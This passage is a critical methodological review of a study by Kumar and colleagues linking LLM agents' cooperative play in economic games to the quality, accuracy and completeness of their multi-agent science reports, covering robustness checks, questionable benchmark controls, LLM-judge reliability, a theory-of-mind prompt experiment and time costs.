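| Revised | +0.651 | −0.520 | +0.131 |
| Revised, two-stage | +0.418 | −0.261 | +0.157 |

The separate estimates vary widely between versions while their sum hardly changes, which is typical of overlapping predictors. The sum suggests that models that take more in general write somewhat higher-quality reports. Kumar and colleagues' explanation, that resource-hungry models produce more output at every stage, is plausible, but it is close to the opposite of a benefit from cooperation.

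The two-stage version in the last row is the study's own robustness check. The main regression estimates the game tendencies and the report equation together, so the report scores can influence the estimates of how a model plays. In the check, Kumar and colleagues estimate the tendencies from the games alone and then relate them to the reports. No estimate changes sign, but three change in whether their interval excludes zero. One is the negative link between weakest-link effort and completeness, whose interval includes zero in the check.

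Kumar and colleagues conclude that very little leaked from the reports to the game scores. That holds for accuracy, where the variation explained falls only from 30.1% to 29.6%. But for quality it falls from 53.3% to 40.5%, and the estimate for extraction with sanctions halves. The check also omits a term for each model, so it can't show whether the intervals are wide enough.

### General ability

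In the main text, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that general ability could explain both good play and good reports. But in the abstract, they describe cooperative disposition as a distinct property of models that general ability doesn't explain.

Support for the stronger statement depends on how well the benchmarks measure ability, and some of the scores look wrong. Qwen3.5-9B has one of the higher MMLU-Pro scores, 82.5, but scores only 51.2 on MATH-500, below the 55.2 of Qwen3-0.6B, a model roughly fifteen times smaller. GPT-OSS-20B scores 30.1 on IFEval, the lowest of all 41. Kumar and colleagues ran both tests themselves because they lacked published scores, and a problem with the answer format or a length limit could easily produce such figures. When a control for ability contains errors, part of the effect of ability can be wrongly attributed to the game scores.

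The benchmarks also don't measure the skills the task demands most, writing working Python code and calling tools over many steps. Instruction-following has a positive estimate for all three outcomes. MMLU-Pro has a negative one for quality (−0.094) and completeness (−0.154), and it is hard to believe that knowing more makes a report worse. Kumar and colleagues reasonably attribute this to overlap between MMLU-Pro, model size and the game scores, but that overlap is also a reason to be careful with the estimates for the games.

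### Judging the reports

GPT-5.4-mini scored every report from 1 to 5 on each outcome, with the correct findings in its prompt. Kumar and colleagues left the leading commercial models out of the experiment partly so that no judge would score its own work. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored the reports from 1,239 of the conditions. The two judges' scores correlated strongly on quality (0.88) and completeness (0.83) but less on accuracy (0.59). Gemini also gave higher accuracy scores, averaging 0.395 on a 0-to-1 scale against 0.255 for GPT-5.4-mini. A score of 0.255 is roughly 2 out of 5, which the scoring guide defines as a report that identifies few true patterns.

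Two human experts also rated 50 reports. They agreed only moderately on accuracy, with a kappa of 0.54. GPT-5.4-mini's scores differed from theirs by 0.68 to 0.82 points on average, depending on the outcome. These differences are about as large as the biggest credible effects. For example, a one-standard-deviation increase in O-Ring withdrawal lowers quality by about 0.65 points on the five-point scale.

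Random errors of this kind cancel out over thousands of reports, but a consistent preference doesn't. If the judge rewards long reports with many numbers, models that write a lot will score well on quality, and those may be the same models that take a lot from a common pool. Comparing the experts' ratings with the judge's separately for models that write long reports and models that write short ones would test for this preference, although 50 reports from 41 models are too few to do it well.

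### Changing the prompt instead of the model

One experiment on cooperation in the study avoids the limit of 41 models. In some runs, Kumar and colleagues asked the agents to consider what the others were thinking, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. The model was the same with and without this instruction, so differences in ability between models can't explain a difference in results.

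In the games, the theory-of-mind prompt moved play 0.035 closer to the group's best outcome, on a scale where 0 is the best outcome and 1 is the uncooperative one. Asking the agents to reason step by step had no effect. In the science task, the theory-of-mind prompt raised completeness by 0.023 and had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality. So the one intervention that made agents more cooperative in the games did little for their reports, but the improvement in the games was also small, and a larger one might carry over better.

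Kumar and colleagues suggest that models may be able to answer questions about what others think without using that ability in a complicated task. Consistent with this, theory-of-mind prompting didn't significantly change how often the teams passed files to each other across 1,159 runs matched on everything except the prompt.

They also counted words in the teams' discussions. Terms associated with cooperation appeared about 22 times per 1,000 words and self-interested terms about 0.2 times. After correction for the number of tests, neither rate was significantly related to how cooperatively a model had played the games. If cooperative models write better reports because they cooperate, the word counts don't show how. Self-interested talk was also so rare in every team that cooperative models may have had little room to do better.

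### How much time the games save

The practical appeal of the games is speed. One sweep of all six takes a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 for one run of the science task. But Kumar and colleagues estimate that a model needs about 20 sweeps for a stable score, which takes half an hour, about as long as three science runs.

A developer who cares about one task could use that half hour to run the task itself three times. The result would be noisy, but it would come from the task that matters to them. The games save more time for a developer who wants to know how a model will do across many tasks and budgets. The study made an average of 424 science runs per model, which would take about 73 hours one after another, nearly 150 times as long as the 20 sweeps (author's arithmetic).

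Either saving depends on the forecast working for a model that wasn't in the study. The full regression, which includes the benchmarks and conditions, explains 30% of the variation in accuracy, 53% in quality and 29% in completeness, but those figures measure its fit to the same 41 models. A developer would want to see it predict results for a model family left out of the fit, and do so better than a forecast from benchmark scores alone. Model makers publish many of those scores, so they cost the developer nothing.
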